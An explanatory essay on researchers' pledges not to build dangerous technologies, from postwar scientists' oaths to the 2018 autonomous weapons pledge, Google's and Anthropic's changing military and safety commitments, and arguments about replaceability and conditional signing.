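# Pledges by researchers not to build dangerous technologies: do they work, and what do they do to talent and secrecy?

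## What is a pledge not to build, and how does it differ from other promises?

A pledge not to build is a personal promise by a researcher or engineer not to work on a named kind of system, such as nuclear warheads, biological weapons or, in recent years, certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). People usually make it by signing a short public text with colleagues. Physicists, biologists and engineers have written many such texts, and argued about them, since 1945. Supporters hope that a weapon will not get built if the people able to build it refuse. Sceptics expect somebody else to take the job, or the work to continue in secret without the more scrupulous people.

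Part of the argument comes from confusion over words, because people use "pledge" and "oath" for promises that have very little in common. *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad* (Lemarchand, 2010) lists about 90 proposals dating from antiquity to 2009, including physicians' oaths, engineers' creeds, a refusal of missile-defence money and an oath for software developers. Only a small minority commit the signer to staying away from a particular weapon.

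### Six kinds of promise

An oath is a solemn, usually public promise that people often make when they enter a profession or start a job. It is one of six things that writers on the subject tend not to distinguish.

| Promise | Who makes it | What it covers | How long it lasts | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ethical oath | A graduate or new professional | Doing good and avoiding harm, in broad terms | A whole career | The person's own conscience |
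| Pledge not to build | A researcher or engineer | Work on a named kind of system | Usually no end date | Loss of reputation among people who know of the promise |
| Refusal of one funder's money | A researcher | Grants from a named source | As long as the funding programme runs | Loss of reputation |
| Moratorium | A research community, or a funder or government that orders a halt | A line of research | A set time, or until the field meets a condition | Colleagues' disapproval; loss of money if a funder stands behind the halt |
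| Call for governments to act | Anyone who signs | Nothing in the signer's own conduct | Until governments respond | None |
| Company commitment | A company's management | Whatever the published policy covers | Until management changes the policy | Bad publicity, unless a law or contract adds more |

A pledge to refuse money differs from a pledge to refuse the work. In 1985 American science and engineering faculty pledged "neither to solicit nor accept" funds from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme known as Star Wars, but a signer could still study lasers on another agency's grant. Their reasons, given in the text Lemarchand reprints, were partly political. They thought that taking the money would lend their universities' names to the programme while officials were seeking support in Congress.

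Unlike both, a moratorium covers people who never signed anything. In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked every laboratory in the world to halt some gene-splicing experiments until the field had assessed the risks. Someone who swears off nuclear weapons normally has no such end point in mind.

Calls on governments often collect the most names, which is unsurprising because signers commit themselves to so little. More than 13,000 scientists signed the chemist Linus Pauling's 1958 petition to the United Nations for an end to nuclear tests, and any of them could then have taken a job at a weapons laboratory without breaking a promise. Some documents combine a call on governments with a personal promise. Signers of the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge called on governments to prevent machines from making the decision to kill, and also promised not to take part in developing such weapons.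 D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, reported that 274 organisations and 3,806 individuals had signed it.

A company's management can usually reverse a commitment it has made. D'Agostino's example is Google, which in 2019 cancelled its AI ethics board less than two weeks after forming it, when employees objected to one of the members. Unlike a company's policy, a personal promise still applies when the employee who made it changes jobs.

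These pledges rarely carry formal penalties. Uppsala University's research-ethics guide, *Appeals and codes*, describes joining such a code as completely voluntary and not a formal commitment. A few drafters wanted something firmer. At a 1971 meeting in Trondheim, the International Society for Social Responsibility proposed a clause for employment contracts that would leave scientists free to disclose their results where their pledge required it. The clause would have protected signers who spoke up, but it included no penalty for those who kept quiet.

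Two variants need their own names because the evidence on them differs. A conditional pledge binds only once a stated number of others have made it. A compulsory oath is one a person must take to get or keep a post, licence or grant, so refusing it carries an immediate penalty.

### How scientists came to have oaths

The earliest oath for scientists in Lemarchand's list comes from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), in which the scholars of an imaginary island swear to keep secret any inventions they judge unfit to publish. A British union of scientific workers tried to promote an oath in 1917 but dropped the idea as impractical. Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, the American anthropologist Gene Weltfish published a pledge to use scientific knowledge for the good of humanity, and proposals multiplied over the following decades.

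The philosopher Karl Popper proposed his pledge at a congress in Vienna in 1968. He outlined three duties for students, in order, but did not write a finished text. The first was to serve the growth of knowledge by searching for truth. The second was to respect teachers and the tradition while keeping a critical attitude and guarding against intellectual arrogance. The third, owed to humanity at large, was to foresee the unintended results of research as far as possible and to warn of its misuse. Popper did not list any kinds of work that scientists should refuse to do.

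In Britain, the engineer Meredith Thring had been pressing for an oath since about 1970. A text that Lemarchand dates to 1987 had 19 initial signatories, including three Nobel laureates (John Kendrew, Abdus Salam and Maurice Wilkins), according to The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath*. They vowed to apply their skills with "the utmost respect for the well-being of humanity", the earth and its species. Lemarchand counts eight proposals in 1987 and notes that this peak coincided with the largest nuclear arsenals in history, some 70,000 warheads. The timing shows when scientists were most worried, but it is not evidence that the oaths contributed to the reductions that followed.

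The best-documented drafting of an oath, in Buenos Aires in 1988, shows why so many oaths are vague. Some members of the committee wanted an explicit refusal of any work with military funding. Others feared that this would split the scientific community and lead to discrimination within it. They settled on an appeal to individual conscience, and the Spanish version ends by leaving any breach to the conscience of the person who swore it. The University of Buenos Aires adopted it as one of several optional formulas for its science graduates, and by Lemarchand's account 70 to 80 per cent of them have chosen it since. At Berkeley in 1984, physics students made a blunter proposal for a voluntary ceremony in which they would refuse military work. A poll found an overwhelming majority in favour, but the head of the department annulled it and rejected the proposal on the grounds that some parents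 were annoyed.

Joseph Rotblat gave the idea its largest audience. He was a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project and later led the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Rotblat (1995), in *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, suggested guidelines for scientists, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath", which he thought would be most valuable for young scientists. He also read out a much stricter demand from Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe called on scientists in all countries to stop work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The two ideas have been linked ever since, though a person could accept Rotblat's oath and reject Bethe's demand.

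Student Pugwash USA, the movement's American student group, adopted the oath rather than the demand. Its 1995 pledge commits signers to consider the ethics of their work before they act, and never to use their training for a purpose "intended to harm" people or the environment. Later oaths have even less to do with weapons. One published by PBS includes a promise of statistical rigour, and *A Scientist's Oath* (Bettridge et al., 2018) calls for an oath mainly to show a distrustful public what scientists stand for.

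### Naming a weapon, or promising to reflect

Depending on its wording, a pledge can forbid certain work or only require signers to consider the work's effects. In the United States in 1984, M. Kellison published a pledge in *Physics Today* whose signers promised never to be involved "in any way with the development or production of nuclear arms". Three years later, Matt Nicodemus and J. Berman wrote one for graduates of Humboldt State University in California, who promised to thoroughly investigate how any job they considered would affect society and the environment, and to "take into account" what they found.

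Suppose one person signs Kellison's text, another signs the Humboldt text, and both then take jobs designing warheads. Kellison's signer has broken the promise, and anybody with a staff list can see it. The Humboldt graduate may have kept hers to the letter by looking into the consequences and taking them into account before she accepted the job. Nobody else can establish what she weighed or how seriously, so the Humboldt text forbids nothing that anyone could check. It may still be worth having if the aim is to make graduates think, but it would be a mistake to count its signers as people a weapons laboratory can no longer hire.

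The prohibition in the Student Pugwash text depends entirely on the word "intended". The biologist Lewis Wolpert objected that the text would rule out all defence work. But an engineer who believes that nuclear deterrence prevents wars could sign it in good faith and go on refining warheads, since as she sees it she intends no harm. Signers of the English version of the Buenos Aires oath promise research that is "truly in the best interest of society and peace". Victor Weisskopf, a veteran of the wartime bomb project, added by hand on his copy "as far as I can judge", a qualification that applies to nearly every oath of this type.

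The Uppsala Code, which Swedish scientists wrote in 1984, partly solves the problem. Under the code, researchers judge their own work privately, but those who find it unethical must publicly stop and state their reasons.

A pledge that names a weapon can still be hard to apply, especially in biology. The biologists and chemists who signed a 1987 pledge of the Committee for Responsible Genetics promised not to engage "knowingly" in research or teaching that furthers the development of chemical and biological warfare agents. They needed the adverb because much of their field is dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm. Knowledge of how a germ evades the immune system helps a vaccine designer, and it could also help someone designing a weapon. In the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), journal editors accepted that bioterrorists might abuse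 published results, but expected "research in the very same fields" to be critical to defence. They also insisted that papers include enough detail for others to reproduce the work, and someone who wanted to misuse it would need the same detail. A physicist who renounces warhead design knows fairly well what she has given up, because it has few civilian uses, but a microbiologist may have to decide experiment by experiment what her pledge rules out.

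### What supporters and opponents say

Supporters of general oaths tend to make modest claims for them. In a text that Student Pugwash circulated, Rotblat wrote that an oath taken on receiving a science degree would at the least have symbolic value, and might make young scientists more aware of the wider issues. Lemarchand, who helped write the Buenos Aires oath, likewise thinks the wording matters less than getting young scientists to reflect at some point on what their work is for, so neither argument depends on anyone turning down a job.

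Opponents worry about who will interpret a pledge. Irving Lerch, then director of international scientific affairs at the American Physical Society, told a 2001 symposium that research one group considers socially constructive may be exploitation to another, and that an oath could give some authority the power to restrict science arbitrarily. He recalled the loyalty oaths of the 1950s, which American universities used against suspected socialists. In stem cell research, for example, somebody who regards an embryo as a human being would read a promise not to harm human beings as a ban on using embryonic cells, and a government that shared this view could hold signers to it. Wolpert added that scientists should not settle such questions for the public on their own.

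The objection is valid, but mainly for broadly worded pledges. "Harm" can very easily be stretched to cover embryology, which is hard to do with "nuclear arms". Narrow pledges are therefore easier to check and harder to abuse, but the Buenos Aires committee discovered that they lack a wording that a large and mixed group of scientists will agree to sign.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's broadest scientific society, convened experts in 2000 to consider an oath and debated the idea at its meeting in San Francisco the following February. Its standing committee on scientific freedom and responsibility then concluded that an oath was neither practical nor useful (Farrar, 2001, *Science body snubs 'impractical' ethics oath*). Lester Crawford, the committee's chairman, told Farrar that the AAAS would drop the idea because of "such tepid interest" among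 scientists. Agreeing on a text was another obstacle, as the ethicist Vivian Weil had collected 101 existing or proposed codes from around the world. Rotblat took comfort in the thousands of young scientists who had signed the student pledge. The committee based its verdict on demand and feasibility, not on any test of whether people who take an oath behave differently.

### Why medicine is an imperfect model

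Nearly all these proposals get their prestige from the Hippocratic oath. Rotblat argued in Physics World that doctors swear it because they hold patients' lives in their hands, and that scientists now hold humanity's in much the same way. But the oath is a small part of what constrains doctors. They also need a licence, which a disciplinary board can take away, and each patient is a particular person who can complain or sue.

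In *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?*, Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2021) examined a modern medical oath clause by clause and found a problem in the opening line, where new doctors swear to keep a "covenant". Doctors make that covenant with fellow physicians and a national accrediting body, but mathematicians mostly have no such body and belong to many separate communities under different job titles. AI is in a similar position. Valerie Pasquarella, a researcher, told D'Agostino in an interview that people in the field need no licence and may never meet those their work affects most. An oath can fade without an institution behind it. Müller and colleagues cite one for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, which a specialist proposed in 2002 and only 75 researchers had signed by 2009.

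Even in medicine, most schools do not require graduates to recite the classical Hippocratic Oath, according to D'Agostino, though many use some other oath. A Cato Institute history cites a 2015 survey of 111 American and Canadian schools, 80 of which had students recite an oath at graduation. More than half of the schools no longer followed either of the two standard modern versions, and many write their own. D'Agostino also recalls that doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners and left Black men with syphilis untreated in an American study, despite medicine's long tradition of oaths.

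Another difference is replaceability, the degree to which someone else will do the work that one person refuses. It directly affects whether a pledge can slow a technology. Replaceability was seldom a problem for medical oaths, because a doctor who refuses to harm a patient has usually spared that patient. But a physicist who refuses to design a warhead spares no one if the laboratory hires somebody equally able.

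## What have AI researchers promised, and what came of it?

The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge of 2018 is the only text signed by large numbers of AI researchers that is clearly a pledge not to build. It is old enough to have a track record, and some of its best-known signers run or work for companies that have since taken on military work. Most other promises in AI either came from companies or asked governments to act while leaving the signers free to carry on as before.

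### The pledge against autonomous weapons

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, announced the pledge at a conference in Stockholm in July 2018. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Conn (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries, as signatories at the launch. Tegmark said he was pleased to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action".

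Because there were no laws against lethal autonomous weapons, signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. The pledge has no end date, though that reasoning makes it sound like a stopgap until governments act.

The pledge covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In the launch announcement, Conn excluded the drones of the time, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. An engineer could therefore sign the pledge and keep designing missile interceptors, or software that recommends targets to an officer who makes the final decision.

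The word "participate" in the promise is fairly easy to apply. Somebody who writes the targeting code for an autonomous weapon participates in developing it. "Support" is much harder to apply, because it may or may not cover an engineer who improves a general-purpose AI model that an army later licenses. Few people had reason to raise this question in 2018, when companies did not yet sell such models to armies, but by 2026 it was the main point in dispute.

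The list had grown to 5,218 signatures by August 2026. Anyone can add a name through a web form, and the total does not separate people who could build such a weapon from people who could not. A philosopher gives up nothing by signing, but Clearpath Robotics, which makes robotic vehicles and signed as a company, might lose some business by keeping the promise.

### A boycott in Korea

Three months before the launch, some of the same researchers had taken a more confrontational approach by boycotting the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), South Korea's leading technical university. KAIST had opened a research centre in February 2018 with Hanwha Systems, a large arms company, and a Korean newspaper reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who also helped to organise the pledge, then gathered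 more than 50 researchers from 30 countries for the boycott.

*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) contains the researchers' letter and the full list of signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known people in the field. The signatories pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until the university's president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

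The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied within a day that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons, using almost the same words as the letter. Walsh at first thought this left "some questions unanswered", as Crowder (2018) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The 56 signatories called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after it became public.

This boycott produced the quickest result in the AI record because the researchers made a single demand of one person who had the authority to meet it, could impose a penalty that a university cares about, and said in advance what would end the boycott. They refused only to cooperate with one institution, so they gave up some conferences and joint papers but no line of research.

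The researchers won an assurance. They had not asked KAIST to close the centre or cut ties with Hanwha, and the terms they announced included no inspection. It is also hard to say whether any project changed, because Shin denied that KAIST had ever planned such weapons. The boycott did not cover Hanwha's own weapons business, which according to the researchers already included a fully autonomous sentry gun.

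### Project Maven and Google's promise

That same spring, Google employees were protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. About 4,000 signed a petition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse. The petitioners asked management for a promise and got one, but most had not pledged anything about their own work.

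Google published its AI principles in June 2018. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that the company would refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. The fullest account of what followed is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by Alex Turner, a critic who was involved in the events and who resigned in 2026 as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. According to Turner, the principles ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and they led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018. The promise therefore did cost Google business for some years.

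Google withdrew from Project Maven after thousands of its employees objected, but the programme continued. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works extensively for the military, took over the work, and Tom's Hardware puts the programme's present size at $13 billion. This is about as direct an example of replaceability as the AI record contains. The handover may still have delayed the work or lowered its quality, though no published comparison shows by how much.

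The 2018 protest had a lasting effect on Google's relations with the military. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March 2026 in which people familiar with the talks said that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered the protest and feared the company might back out again.

By then Google had dropped its written promise. On 4 February 2025 it published new principles without the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance, in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind and then its chief executive. Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge. According to Turner, he later told staff that the principles had not changed and that the test was now whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objected that a principle has to rule something out in advance, or else people can talk themselves out of it when the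 time comes. He is right that the two versions differ in kind. Outsiders could name projects that Google had promised to refuse under its 2018 principles, but now management weighs each case and nobody outside can show that it weighed wrongly.

The old wording, however, might not have stopped Google from selling a general-purpose AI model to the Pentagon. Google could have pointed out that such a model's principal purpose is not to be a weapon.

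### What the signers' companies did next

Both DeepMind and its founders signed the 2018 pledge. In May 2024 some 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts (Nover, 2024). Their immediate concern was Google's sale of cloud computing services to armed forces, which is very different from building an autonomous weapon.

A Pentagon contest in early 2026 came closer to the subject of the pledge, offering $100 million for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Elon Musk had signed the pledge in 2018 (Meyer, 2018, *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*). His rocket company, SpaceX, and its AI subsidiary, xAI, both entered the contest, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

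Their entry does not by itself show that Musk broke his promise. The first task was to develop software that turns a person's spoken order into instructions for many drones. But later phases were to cover target acquisition and ultimately engagement, according to the Pentagon's description in The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. If Musk's companies helped build drones that chose and attacked targets on their own, he would have broken the pledge on any reading. It is unclear from public reports whether the drones would operate that way.

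Google entered the same contest but withdrew on 11 February, after its submission had been among the successful ones, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. The company thus turned down weapons work a year after deleting its promise to do so. Some of its internal review process evidently survived that deletion, though it is unknown whether the reviewers considered the 2018 pledge.

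In late April Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". On 1 May the Pentagon announced such agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The Google contract includes a sentence that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions and requires it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, Tom's Hardware reported.

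Employees protested again, with much less effect. More than 600 signed a letter to the chief executive before the deal, and a DeepMind researcher interviewed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) estimated that the number later reached about a thousand. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Project Maven and was also interviewed, said that layoffs had weakened the employees' position and that Google had learned from 2018 to restrict internal discussion, shutting down many mailing lists and the internal social network. Competition also made the protest less effective, because the Pentagon had to look for a replacement in 2018, while in 2026 several rivals had already accepted similar terms.

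### Have the signers kept their word?

Turner thinks the signers who stayed at Google have not kept their pledge. Besides Hassabis, they included Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Turner argues that they were building the best AI they could for a company that supplied it to a military interested in autonomous weapons. Google had also signed away its power to restrict how the AI was used. In his view, their work therefore supported the development of such weapons. He thinks an honest signer would
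 explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or quit.

Google's defenders have a reasonable reply. Google spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company still backed the consensus against autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Even the anonymous DeepMind researcher, who opposed the deal, told Nolan that models like Gemini are currently too slow and too large to run on a drone. Turner's broad reading of "support", taken strictly, would also cover people who design chips or run data centres for companies with similar contracts, and most signers in 2018 probably didn't think they were promising that much.

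A signer at Google cannot find out who is right, because the networks are classified and the company has no veto that would require the Pentagon to tell it what the models are for. An engineer therefore may not know whether they are keeping the promise or breaking it. A pledge written for people who knowingly build a particular weapon gives poor guidance to people who build a general-purpose system and never see how it is used.

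Dean's case shows that even when a researcher leaves, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a pledge was the reason. In March 2026 he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, and in August he left Google. In a note added to his essay, Turner praised Dean for honouring the pledge but conceded that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean was leaving to start a company with several colleagues, and that Google would invest in it. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, did give the military contracts as her reason when she resigned in October, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

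Most signers never have to choose between the pledge and their job. Russell and Bengio work outside the companies concerned and keep the pledge by not building weapons. Turner was disappointed that neither made a public statement while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic. But Russell did call the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage at a conference, and nobody who signed in 2018 had promised to campaign. Only the fairly small number of signers whose employers might sell to an army would have to give something up to keep the pledge. Among these, the public record contains one contest that Google abandoned, possibly for reasons unrelated to the pledge, and no confirmed case of a prominent signer giving up a job because of it.

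### Oaths for AI engineers

Two recent oaths are broader in scope, and most of their clauses are much vaguer. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, proposed a "Hinton Oath" after watching her son recite the physicians' oath at his medical school. She wrote it herself, as a tribute to Hinton's warnings about AI. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025), Suskind writes that the aim is "not to slow engineers down" but to guide them.

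Most of her nine promises concern attitude. For example, engineers would use their skills to improve human life and treat with dignity the people whose stories are in their data. Two are prohibitions, under which engineers would not build systems designed to deceive, including deepfakes, and would "not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed".

Taken literally, that last clause is stricter than anything in the 2018 pledge. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. An engineer who had sworn the oath could hardly take part in such a release. At a frontier AI laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models, what the clause allowed would depend on whether people can control the next model, and researchers there disagree about that. Each engineer would have to decide alone, and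 most would presumably decide that their project was safe enough. Suskind offered the oath as a starting point for people with more expertise, and it has no list of signers.

The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) backs the Oxford Oath. A group of Christian academics began drafting it after engineers in the industry approached Oxford theologians for ethical guidance. According to OCTAI's *Methodology*, the group held a year of round-table talks with scientists, engineers and philosophers. People can swear the oath in a religious or a secular form.

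In OCTAI's public draft, *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, those who take the oath promise to bring "optimism and caution" to their work, to make it "governable", and to "build with restraint". They do not rule out building any kind of system. In the open letter that serves as the oath's preamble, the signers say that when conscience and job conflict, they will "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and they acknowledge that people differ widely in their power to change anything or speak out. An engineer could keep all of these promises on any AI project, much as the Humboldt graduate could in a warhead laboratory.

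So far hardly anyone has had the chance to formally swear the AI Oath. OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* page had 97 confirmed signatories in late May 2026, but they had signed the letter, not the oath. Lyndon Drake, the Oxford chaplain and researcher leading the work, explained the delay in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (Drake, 2026). He wrote that an oath should last for a very long time, so the group wanted some months of reflection before forming a fellowship of people who had professed it. He expects the oath to help the many AI workers who are not in charge of anything but still make moral decisions every day, which is a sensible aim but has little to do with slowing the technology.

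Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would tie an oath to a professional licence. She told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that AI engineering should become a profession like medicine, with an association that investigates, disciplines and protects its members. An engineer could then refuse an order on the grounds that it violates professional standards, without having to resign. Neither Suskind's text nor Oxford's offers this protection. Sharma does not expect a slowdown in America unless rival countries also agree to one.

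### Appeals to governments

The statements that have drawn the most attention since 2025 do not commit their signers to anything in their own work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, about 26 times as many as the institute's weapons pledge had collected in eight years.

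The comparison is rough because the statement appeals to the general public and far more people were worried about AI in 2025 than in 2018. Like Pauling's petition against nuclear tests, the statement leaves its signers free to work on the technology they want stopped.

An engineer who signs and continues that work may believe that a halt would be good if everyone observed it but pointless if she stopped alone, so she isn't necessarily a hypocrite. The same reasoning supports asking governments to act, and it underlies proposals for a walkout that would start only once enough colleagues had agreed to join.

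Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, thought the statement failed even as an appeal because it was too vague to turn into policy. He objected that it did not define superintelligence in terms a law could use, and that it was unclear how scientists could reach a consensus that a system was safe if nobody was allowed to develop it. The statement's defenders replied that it was meant to show how many people, including prominent scientists, oppose a race to superintelligence, and was never meant as a draft law. They argued that others would then feel able to voice their opposition, and experts could work out the details.

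The reply works for a petition, since people have long signed calls for disarmament without specifying how inspections would work. Ball's objection would be far more damaging to a personal pledge with the same wording, because every signer would immediately have to apply the definition to her own job. An engineer who swore not to develop superintelligence would need to know whether the next model counts, and she couldn't tell from the statement.

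*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, makes a more modest request. Its signatories want the US government to help build the tools that would make it possible to slow AI development, but they do not promise to slow down themselves. A copy dated 28 July has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. Anonymous names can add weight to an appeal if the organisers have checked them, but they would be of little use on a pledge not to build, which only the signer's reputation backs. The large anonymous share also suggests that many signers expected trouble just for asking for such tools, let alone for refusing work.

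In October, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in another appeal, which called for robust regulation of advanced AI, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). Bengio has now signed a boycott, a pledge not to build and a call for regulation, but only the pledge restricts what he may work on for the rest of his career.

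### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Companies can promise far more than an individual can, because they control whole research programmes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the best-known such promise in 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with the models' abilities. As written, this went well beyond anything in the researchers' own texts, since it would have stopped the work of an entire frontier laboratory.

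In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. The company argued that if it stopped alone while less careful developers continued, the world might become less safe. The argument may well be correct, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. As with most company commitments, management could make the change on its own.

That same month, Anthropic kept another promise under heavy pressure. Its Pentagon contract limited the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon demanded that it drop those limits. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic went to court, where a judge blocked enforcement. Turner takes this as proof that a company's ethics can win against profit and pressure.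 It does show that a company may keep a promise when doing so threatens its business, but within weeks the same management chose to defend one commitment and give up another.

An employee who had relied on the commitment to pause was in a weak position once it was gone, because she had never personally promised to stop and her colleagues had never promised her that they would.

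## How could a pledge slow a technology, and would conditional signing help?

A pledge slows a technology directly only if four things happen. People with skills the project needs must sign it, and they must keep their word when doing so requires sacrifice. Their employers must then fail to find equally able replacements. Finally, the lost work must affect the result, which it may not if a shortage of money or computer chips was already holding the project back.

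A long list of signatures is weak evidence that a pledge will cause delay, because its effect shrinks at each step. As a made-up example, if 30 per cent of the relevant engineers sign, 80 per cent of the signers keep their word, and employers replace half of those who leave with people just as good, the project ends up short of 12 per cent of its engineers (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5). That could cause a real delay if engineers were the scarce resource, but almost none if chips were. If employers could replace everyone who left, the pledge would cause no shortage even if every signer kept it.

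### Indirect routes

A pledge can also slow a technology by influencing people who never signed it. Legislators may take it as a warning from experts. Students may come to see the work as shameful and train for something else. Or the pledge may become an accepted norm in the field, so that a later law meets less resistance.

A pledge is a strong signal only if signers sacrifice something by signing it. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies eventually signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter to the US government. But Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. Most signers therefore weren't defying their employers. A legislator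 could learn from the letter that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not what they would give up to get it.

Stigma makes it harder to replace researchers who refuse the work, because it shrinks the pool of people an employer can hire. But it has to compete with pay. A writer excerpted in The Scientist's *So They Say* found it hardly surprising that moral pleas had diverted few scientists from military work, and thought the obvious remedy was to stop offering the incentives that drew them to weapons laboratories.

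One argument for norms is that they can take hold before laws do. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, warn that legislation moves more slowly than technology and may arrive only after customary practice has set in. A pledge that most of a field observes could shape that practice early. A later ban would then require no change from people who already abstain, and lawmakers could use wording that researchers have already tried.

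The direct steps all have to succeed, but any one of the indirect routes might be enough. Suppose 50 engineers out of 5,000 resign over a weapon, and their employers replace them all within a month. The pledge has failed directly, but if some of the 50 then testify to a parliament and it bans the weapon as a result, the pledge has still worked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, holds that quitting a major AI laboratory while raising the alarm obviously works. If he is right, it must work indirectly, since the laboratories that people have quit so far have kept training models. Indirect effects are very hard to measure, so it is easy to claim one for almost any pledge.

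### "If I don't, somebody else will"

The standard objection to refusing is that somebody else will do the work. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this objection in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out that another applicant will take the job if he turns it down.

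Glover distinguished this from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered that excuse with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each stealing one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling some moral qualms, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anybody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of the total, not as zero. An engineer among thousands who brings a dangerous system forward by an hour is in much the same position as a bandit.

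But the bean argument doesn't apply to the chemical-weapons scientist, because his replacement would do his full share. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help much either. The philosopher David Lyons argued that a fair version of this question must describe the situation fully, including the equally qualified applicant waiting for the job. The question then becomes what would happen if every scientist in that position accepted the job, and the answer is the same as before.

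Glover thought the side effects of refusing gave a better reply. The scientist who refuses can look for more useful work. A refusal on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets him campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Had he taken the job, the rejected applicants would probably just have complained about the job market. Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can get away with. He doubted this was sustainable, because someone who lies constantly at work may find it hard not to lie elsewhere.

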